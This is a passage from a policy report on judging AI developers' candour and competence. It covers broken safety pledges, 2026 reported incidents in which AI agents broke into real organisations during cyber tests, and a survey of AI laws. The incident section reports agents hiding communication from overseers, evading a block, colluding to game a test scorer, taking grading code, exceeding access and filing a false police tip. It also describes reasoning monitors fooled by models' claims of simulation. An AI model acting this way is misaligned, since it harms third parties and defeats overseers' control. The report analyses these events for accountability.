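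*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing about six anonymous people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One source said that nobody had ever defined how to calculate the 20 per cent, which could have meant an equal amount in each of four years or most of it in the fourth. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Tech Brew summarises a later New Yorker report that put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

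OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. In a July 2024 letter, members of the US Senate (2024) asked the company whether it still planned to honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it did, and that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work throughout the company, not just one team. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said much the same in a post quoted by NDTV.

OpenAI's reading makes the pledge almost impossible to check, since many kinds of work can count as safety. It also makes the pledge easy to keep, because the 20 per cent applied to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which is a small part of what it has today. The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the pledge on this reading. But OpenAI made the pledge when it announced the team, to show how seriously it took the team's work, so the narrower reading seems closer to what people understood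 at the time. On that reading, OpenAI probably broke the pledge.

This is also one of the easier disputes for a regulator to settle. OpenAI set the team's computing budget every quarter, so it should have records of what it allocated. The records would not show which reading was correct, but they would give the regulator a figure to use instead of six anonymous accounts.

### The ratings of 2026

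For the latest index, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute gave the panel evidence on 37 indicators, and each expert decided how much weight to give each one. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The panel relied mainly on public information up to June 3, 2026, and had to assume that the companies' official reports were true. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns.

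The grades measure how good a company's safety practices are, not whether it does what it says. Anthropic received the highest grade for its framework, a B-, although one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A detailed framework can still be better after being weakened than a thin one that a company has fully followed. The panel even gave some credit to companies that had signed safety commitments but never published a framework. A regulator interested in character would need to record separately what each company had promised and what it did.

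| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House items with public evidence, out of 30 (Wang and colleagues) | 25 | 24 | 23 (Google) | 20 | Did not sign |
| Safety framework by February 2025 | Kept | Kept | Kept | On time, but incomplete according to The Midas Project | Late |
| Promise to stop if risks are too high | Revised | Openly revised | Revised | Revised | Partly unmet: framework covered release only |
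| A promise of the company's own | Fifth of 2023 computing power: probably broken | Threshold for AI-accelerated progress: declared | Gemini 2.5 Pro safety report: late | Specification of how its models should behave: not published by June 2026 | Revised framework within three months: late |
| Grade for safety framework, 2026 | C+ | B- | C | C- | D |
| Overall grade, 2026 | C | C+ | C | D+ | F |

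OpenAI and Anthropic look worse in some rows of the table than they would if they had promised less. Meta never pledged a fixed share of its computing power to safety research, so it could not fall short. xAI has no White House score, and the institute did not list it among the companies that had weakened a promise to pause, but neither fact shows that xAI was more careful.

### Whether penalties would stop companies making promises

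If a regulator counted a developer's broken promises against it, but not its failure to make promises, the developer's lawyers would have good reason to advise it to promise nothing. They might also advise it to make only promises too vague to break. The public would then know less about what developers intended to do, and the companies most open about their intentions would suffer most.

This is a serious objection to fining a company for every voluntary promise it breaks, but a weaker one to treating a broken promise as one piece of evidence about character, as the NRC did when it recorded deviations at South Texas. A utility that needed a licence still had to persuade the NRC that it would build the plant properly, and promising extra checks was one way to do so. A regulator of AI could similarly ask every applicant, including those that had promised nothing, what it would do if a model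 crossed a dangerous threshold.

The developers' record also suggests that competition has already discouraged firm promises. Four companies weakened their commitments to stop even though no regulator had penalised them, so leniency did not preserve those promises. The threat of penalties might have made the companies revise them sooner.

Some critics conclude that a promise nobody can enforce is worth little. TheZvi reports that after Anthropic's revision some people dismissed all safety commitments by AI companies as worthless. The Midas Project complained that companies could profit from the reputation their promises gave them without keeping those promises. In an early example, four developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according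 to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. The next month, sixteen companies signed a new set of voluntary promises at the Seoul summit.

Unenforced promises have had some value, though. Outsiders could see that Anthropic had changed its position only because the company had put the old one in writing. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the voluntary frameworks also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But nobody could rely on developers to keep their promises once doing so became expensive, which is when a promise to stop matters.

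A licensing regulator has a further reason to count broken promises against a developer. Developers will want it to treat their frameworks and pledges as evidence that they are responsible, and it cannot sensibly give a company credit for making a promise but ignore whether the company kept it. The worry that this will deter companies from making promises is also much weaker where a law requires them to publish and follow a framework, because they can no longer respond by promising nothing.

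### When a revision is a breach

Under the Seoul commitments, companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that the companies explain the changes and their reasons in public. Those approaches seem to include the promise to stop. A company could therefore argue that it had honoured the agreement while abandoning the strongest promise in it. That would make the promise close to optional, but the British and South Korean governments announced the agreement with this wording, and it would be harsh to call a published and explained revision a breach.

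A developer should change its framework if it learns that one of its tests misses a dangerous ability or that a safeguard does not work. A regulator that held such a change against the developer would be rewarding companies for keeping bad tests.

Anthropic's 2026 revision is harder to judge because the company justified it mainly by competition and regulation, not by new evidence that its models were less dangerous than it had feared. Rivals' behavior is relevant, since it affects how much good a pause by one company would do. But a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing hurts its business. By weakening the promise as competition grew, Anthropic gave a regulator some reason to doubt how much it would give up to follow its own safety rules, which is close to what the South Texas board meant by character. A regulator should also count Anthropic's candor about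 the change in its favor.

Anthropic also changed its text before anyone had shown that the old version required it to pause, whereas OpenAI gave its wider reading of the compute pledge only after former employees and journalists had said that the Superalignment team never got its share. If their accounts are right, the new reading does not cure the breach, because the team had already gone without the compute. A company that wants credit for revising a promise honestly has to publish the revision before it stops complying.

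## The 2026 agent break-ins: what AI developers disclosed and when

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their AI agents had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task on its own, sometimes for many hours. The incidents are useful evidence about candour because each company had to decide what to tell people about its agents' break-ins.

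An agent's escape from a test is evidence about the model and about the competence of the people who built and monitored the test. Their candor is a separate matter that depends on what they knew and whom they told, so a careless company can still report its mistakes honestly.

Most of the break-ins happened in tests of hacking ability. In these tests, the developer gives the agent a made-up network and asks it to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The developer usually turns off the safeguards that limit hacking in its public products, to measure what the underlying model can do. Such a test is safe only if the agent can't reach real systems.

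### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Between July 9 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the agents. The agents had reached internal credentials, a database and five customer datasets.

Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16. On July 21, OpenAI said its models were responsible, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the breach "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

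Accounts differ on who found the break-in first. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI said that its security team had noticed the unusual activity, that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it on its own systems, and that the two teams had then made contact. But ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that sources told Reuters OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face published its post. If the sources are right, OpenAI's monitoring failed for days and the company publicly claimed credit it did not deserve. A regulator could demand OpenAI's internal records, which should settle the question.

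OpenAI said little at first. On July 23 its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying that the company was still investigating (Fortune, 2026). On July 28 Hugging Face presented a 23-page report to which OpenAI had contributed, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own blog post (Fortune, 2026). A company can say little early on and still be candid, because it should not announce facts it has not checked. But OpenAI also said in that update that it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026).

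That reassurance soon looked doubtful. In early August OpenAI's executives said that the agents had been leaving messages for each other before the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had discovered the messages in early July, apparently had an internal security incident on July 4, and then stopped the agents from posting. The agents found another way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face a few days later. OpenAI has also said, in a passage quoted in TheZvi's *AI #195* (2026), that on July 19 five agents ran commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code. The update, written nine days after that episode, was misleading if OpenAI's staff already knew about it and premature if they found out later.

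Outside investigators then changed the account further. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarised their findings in late August. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unauthorised message board and worked together for days to trick the system that scored their tests. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had reported that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a test, according to The Decoder, but METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

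OpenAI set some of the limits of this investigation. It mostly covered July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident, so it is a better guide to what the agents did than to how OpenAI's staff handled the warning on July 4. According to a statement in the report, reposted by beSpacific (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. Some critics still objected to OpenAI getting credit for an independent inquiry conducted on OpenAI's terms, and wanted compulsory investigations like those that follow plane crashes.

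OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails in OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This admission counts against OpenAI's competence, because the company had software that could have caught the break-in but apparently did not run it on the tests. OpenAI also promises in the report to make its process for responding to incidents more centralised.

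### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic began looking for break-ins because of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on July 23, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day the company had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In the most serious, a model took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic notified the organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

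An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the test machines were connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models in its instructions that the machines were not. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have checked the connections beforehand and read the records more thoroughly. The evidence had been in those records for months, and the company found it within a day or so of looking.

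The July account was wrong in two ways. The search had missed some of the records, and the account left out a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic disclosed this on September 9, after a search of roughly 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic also withdrew its explanation. In July it had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, because the models believed the real systems were part of a simulation. It now concluded that the models had tended to disregard strong evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their written reasoning.

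As far as Anthropic's account shows, no public challenge from outside forced this correction, although preparing for METR's review did bring the fourth case to light. The original mistake looks honest. Anthropic had relied on the models' accounts of themselves, and a developer that does this can mislead a regulator unintentionally. But the first explanation also suited Anthropic, which after only a week of study had used it to contrast its own incidents with OpenAI's.

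Some observers doubted that the July disclosure was a sign of integrity. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* treated it partly as marketing, and one of the firm's analysts joked that Anthropic was boasting about three break-ins. A company may benefit from showing that its models are powerful, but that motive does not explain why Anthropic would later announce that its models had behaved worse than it first said and that its pre-release tests had given no warning of this.

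Anthropic gave METR more access than OpenAI had given it. Anthropic's initial agreement with METR ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covered records from outside the period of the incidents. It also let employees share confidential information with the investigators.

### The British test and the false police tip

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found another case in its tests of Claude Mythos 5 and published it on August 4. In 9 of 43 test runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic released its assessment on October 23, alongside an independent report. It deserves little credit for disclosure, since AISI published first, but it also deserves only part of the blame, because AISI had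 deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covered less serious behaviour. Claude had submitted forms on real websites when it should not have, and had worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, which then directed AI companies to secure their systems. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

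The company described the effects as minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their own request, so outsiders cannot easily check this.

On July 18 a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and that nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic told the police 81 days after the submission, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police publicly called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

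Most of the delay may have come before Anthropic knew about the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip only after more than two months. If so, the company told the police within about three weeks of finding out. The main failure would then be poor monitoring, although three weeks is still a long time to leave a false tip in the records of a murder inquiry.

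### How the disclosures compare

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). A confirmation is weaker evidence of candor than an announcement, because a company may confirm an incident only after a journalist has asked. A regulator would need to know when each company learned of the break-ins before deciding how open it had been.

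| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When victims and officials learned | When the public learned | Later corrections and disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 9–13 | Disputed: OpenAI says both companies detected it | Hugging Face detected it itself; regulators unclear | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI | METR revised the agents' motive and added to the account of their scale |
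| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | Anthropic, by July 24 | Anthropic sent notices on July 27, but had not reached one victim by July 30; regulators unclear | July 30 | Anthropic withdrew its explanation on September 9 |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic, in August | Victims by September 9; regulators unclear | September 9 | The case itself corrected the July count |
| AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 | By August 4 | AISI | AISI is a government body; victims unclear | August 4, from AISI | Anthropic and AISI published further assessments in October |
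| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | Anthropic, reportedly after more than two months | October 7 | October 9 | Police objected to the delay |
| Claude's other actions on real websites | Unclear | Anthropic | Agencies and the White House by October 9 | October 9 | None known |
| Meta's and Google's cases | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | August (Meta), September (Google) | Unclear |

Anthropic published the first three cases within a week of finding them, well inside the thirty days that the FCC gave RKO to report important changes. But it took about seven months to notice the January break-in, so its record looks much worse if the delay is measured from the incident rather than from its discovery.

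Even a complete table of disclosed incidents would not rank the companies fairly, because a company that searches its records harder will have more to report. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

### California's lawsuit and the European enquiries

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI has admitted that its agents carried out the attack, but the claims that it was foreseeable and that the safeguards were legally inadequate are still unproven.

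The July 4 incident helps the state's case because OpenAI knew that its agents were communicating without permission, changed its systems to stop them, and kept running agents that got around the change within days. OpenAI could answer that it acted on the warning and could not have predicted an attack on another company from some unauthorised messages. The outcome may depend on what its staff wrote to each other between July 4 and July 9, which a court can order the company to produce.

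By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission's enquiries and reported plans are not findings of wrongdoing, and California's claims are unproven, so neither would have counted against a licensee under the FCC's 1986 policy on misconduct outside broadcasting.

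### The risk report that METR disputed

Victims can sometimes discover a break-in from the traces it leaves on their computers, but outsiders are much less likely to discover how fast a developer's research is moving. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much its research was accelerating. In a review published in November, METR said the report had understated the acceleration.

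METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. A company whose models improve faster than expected has less time to test each one and build safeguards for the next.

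METR's criticism does not establish that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone. Measuring the speed of research involves judgment, and Anthropic's staff may have believed their lower estimate. A regulator would need to see the data and drafts they had in August. If those already pointed to a much faster pace and the report left that out, the omission would be a serious failure of candor, even though Anthropic later gave METR the data that exposed it.

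Anthropic declared on November 10 that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, five days after METR published its assessment. Anthropic should get less credit for the declaration because the review came first. It should still get some, since it chose to let METR conduct the review and could have disputed the conclusion.

Readers cannot see much of the basis for METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers speed up their own work. This is plausible, since rivals could copy the ways a company uses AI to accelerate research, but the redactions could also spare Anthropic embarrassment or protect its commercial secrets.

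METR was better placed than the NRC was in the Three Mile Island case, because the NRC never saw the grand jury's evidence. METR had seen what Anthropic withheld from the public and could say how important it was. But METR has no power to compel a company to share evidence. A regulator could require the full evidence in confidence, which would meet Anthropic's stated concern. If the company still refused, its refusal would be stronger evidence about its candor than the redactions are.

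### Weighing disclosure against the incidents

The best evidence of candor in these cases is Anthropic's decision to tell two organisations about break-ins they had not noticed. If Anthropic had stayed silent, the victims might never have found out, and it could probably have avoided the embarrassment. Cruise, by contrast, left the dragging out of its briefings to regulators after its crash. Anthropic's disclosure would be stronger evidence if it had come before OpenAI's, when nobody was asking AI companies about escaped agents and no rival had already taken the worst of the publicity.

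OpenAI had less choice about disclosure, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach. OpenAI's later openness is still some evidence in its favour. It admitted to the earlier messages, let outside investigators in and published a long technical report. In September, according to Fortune, it disclosed six more reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by AI models. But much of this came after pressure from researchers, executives and the press, which makes it weaker evidence, as pressure also did for the reforms at South Texas.

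Honest disclosure of failures gives a regulator good reason to believe a company's next report, but little reason to think its next test will be secure. Both companies ran capable agents without their usual safeguards and without making sure that the agents were contained. This was a failure of competence, and OpenAI's was more serious because it had a warning five days before the attack began.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists changes the company made after the incidents. According to its September report, new monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the same behaviour in trials. Separate monitors that review the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying case, because they also treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. A regulator could repeat such trials itself, and would learn more from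 them about how the next test will go than from Anthropic's willingness to report these incidents.

Slow detection is harder to classify. A company that reads few of its own records will find few incidents, and can truthfully say that it reported each one promptly. If a regulator measures delay from discovery, it gives developers a reason not to look. It could instead measure delay from when reasonable monitoring would have found the problem. By that standard, Anthropic was months late in disclosing the January break-in, however quickly it did so after finding out.

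## What AI laws and bills let a regulator consider about a developer

No AI law in California, New York or the European Union requires a developer to show that it is honest, competent or likely to follow the rules before it releases a model. These laws mostly punish specific false statements and rule violations after they occur. Several bills before the US Congress would let officials block a model, but the decision would depend mainly on how dangerous the model is, not on the developer's record.

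### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), under the law the state trusts companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the means to check their claims.

The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Coverage therefore depends on both the model and the developer. The main duties are these:

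- A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
- No developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its models. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks either.
- A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.
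- Developers may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company.

Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not require developers to get permission to release models, so there is no permission to suspend or revoke.

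California's rule on false statements is less strict than the nuclear rule but stricter than the 1952 broadcasting law. A developer can break it without intending to deceive, but not with a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

The duty to follow the framework is stricter than the NRC's position at South Texas, where a broken promise counted against the company but was not a violation. However, the developer writes the framework and can change it. A company that weakened a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would comply with this part of the law if it published the change and its reasons on time.

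The reporting duty has a larger gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with an early federal draft and notes that the state definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. They also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A developer could therefore argue that it did not have to report an agent that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody. If that reading is right, much of what the AI companies disclosed about the 2026 break-ins was voluntary. That makes the disclosures better evidence of candor, but it also means the state depends on companies choosing to disclose such incidents.

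### The complaint against OpenAI

In February 2026 The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul commitments, alleged that OpenAI had already broken the new law. According to Fortune, OpenAI had classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at that level in case the model deceived people or sabotaged safety research, and the group said that OpenAI had released the model without them.

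OpenAI replied that its framework required these safeguards only when a model combined hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the complaint remains unproven. The later break-in at Hugging Face shows why such safeguards matter but does not prove that the February release was unlawful.

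OpenAI had defended its pledge of computing power in a similar way. Courts often interpret an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks. Adding one would give developers a reason to write clearly, although some might write less.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to SB 53 and is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also gives past conduct a limited role by raising the maximum fine from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. Illinois has since enacted a law on the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

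The RAISE Act places its new AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That department already considers the "character and general fitness" of companies that want to lend money to consumers and can refuse them a licence, but it will have no such power over AI developers.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test these models, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds for a fine include intentionally or negligently giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Cruise's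 incomplete crash reports would probably have met that standard, whether or not anyone at Cruise meant to deceive.

If a company under investigation offers to reduce a risk, the European law also lets the Commission make the offer binding and close the matter. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take account of these commitments and any the company has made under the official code of practice. None of the other laws in force comes as close to having a regulator weigh a developer's promises. However, a company can get credit for signing the code before anyone knows whether it will follow it.

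The Commission reportedly plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, which could be the first serious test of these powers. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers the companies' internal tests. If they are right, the Commission could examine a released model but not the kind of test from which the agents escaped.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with five cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since published a revised version without him, but the provisions below come from the July text.

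Like SB 53, the bill covers developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and its duties grow with the size of the company. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" one has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department before they could build or run a frontier model. The form asks for the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and a false entry could cost the company $10,000 a day. WOKO lost its radio licence for hiding the same sort of information about its owners. The Commerce Department, however, could not refuse to register a developer on the grounds that it distrusted the owners, so registration would be much weaker than the licence it resembles.

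The bill would do more to build a record of each company's conduct. Every year an outside auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework and report any material deviation, along with the company's explanation. This would be more systematic than the NRC's record of deviations at South Texas. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment of a very large developer after a serious incident. Violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day.

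The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model, or its use, only after finding that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", so a company's poor record would not be enough. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In an emergency, the Secretary could act first on a preliminary judgment, for up to 45 days. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, whereas in nuclear licensing the applicant has to prove its fitness.

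The bill does not make honesty a condition of permission, but a developer's dishonesty could still affect the result as evidence about the model's risk. For example, a developer might answer an emergency order by saying that a new safeguard, which only it has tested, has removed the danger. The Secretary would have to decide whether to believe this, and any earlier false reports from the company would be a good reason not to.

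The FRONTIER Act's rule on honesty is narrower than California's. It forbids a developer to knowingly "convey a false impression" in the reports it publishes with new models, which would cover a technically true but misleading account like RKO's. The rule does not apply to incident reports, the kind of document in which Cruise omitted the dragging. A separate federal law, however, makes it a crime to knowingly lie to the government. The July text would also have overridden state laws on AI disclosure, probably including California's broader rule. The Institute for Law & AI had criticised an earlier draft for overriding too much state law, and Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place.

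The bill would license only the independent verifiers that very large developers would have to hire. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, explain its methods and list its staff's technical qualifications. It would lose its licence if its plan was materially misleading or if it seriously departed from the plan. These requirements resemble the test of competence and character that the NRC applied to utilities, but the bill applies them to the verifiers rather than the developers.

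### The other American proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised bill with two newer proposals that would give the government more control over models. One of these is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires a developer to get approval before releasing each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as approval of the model and mention no separate test of the developer's fitness.

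The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block unacceptably dangerous ones. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require the company itself to limit how fast its models' abilities grow and to keep people in control of its research. CAISI might sensibly set tighter limits for a company with a bad record, but Hashim and colleagues do not describe any rule requiring it to do so.

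The draft's sponsors want to make trust less important. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs argued in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise". Evaluators inside a company would see more than outsiders do, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission relied on the utility for most of what it knew about the South Texas nuclear plant, even with a resident inspector there. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start.

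Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. According to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), a company spokesperson said the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. The Next Web reported that the evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Requiring the government to go to court first would protect developers from the kind of pressure ABC faced, but it could be too slow once a model was doing damage.

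The Trump administration has been reviewing models before release without a new statute. In July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the reviews were officially voluntary but that it was unclear whether companies could decline in practice. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had not published its framework, so the public could not tell whether a developer's record counted. The FCC was able to pressure ABC even under public criteria, and secret criteria would make it easier still for officials to favour or punish a company for its politics.

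| Law or proposal | What decides who is covered | Power to stop a model | How a developer's past conduct can matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Model and developer | None | Penalties for misleading statements and for not following its framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Model and developer | None | Higher maximum fine for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Model | Yes | Fines for misleading information; commitments count when the Commission sets a fine |
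| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Model and developer | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | Yearly audits, extra assessments and penalties; can be evidence of risk |
| MONITOR Act | Model | Yes, each release needs approval | No separate fitness test reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Model, with some powers over the company | Yes | No separate fitness test reported |
| Anthropic's bill | Most powerful models and their developers | Only through a court | No separate fitness test reported |

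### Licensing the model or regulating the company

Researchers have mostly debated what a law should cover rather than which developers a regulator should trust. Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. A licence to deploy is easier to base on tests, because the model already exists. A regulator would have to grant a licence to develop before anyone could test the finished model, so it would need to rely much more on the developer's plans, security and staff. The Midland argument that a programme depends on the people who carry it out would then apply fully.

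Another approach is approval regulation, in which a company must run required experiments and may sell its product only if the government accepts the results, as with new drugs. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill, would have worked roughly this way. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), a developer could not have released an advanced system until it met safety criteria tested by the Department of Energy, which would have examined components such as the system's training data and weights. One purpose stated in the bill's text (U.S. Congress, 2025) was to base regulatory decisions on "empirical testing".

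Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined FDA-style approval in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) and thought a simple version would fit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define because developers and users keep changing a model after release, and nobody can list all the harms to test for. Both problems make the developer's conduct after approval more important, because approval covers only the version that was tested and the harms it was tested for.

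In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models, partly because the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that did better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. It is also unclear what should count towards a computing threshold when a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, restarts a failed training run, or lets a model keep learning after release. Companies could exploit the counting rules to stay just under the threshold.

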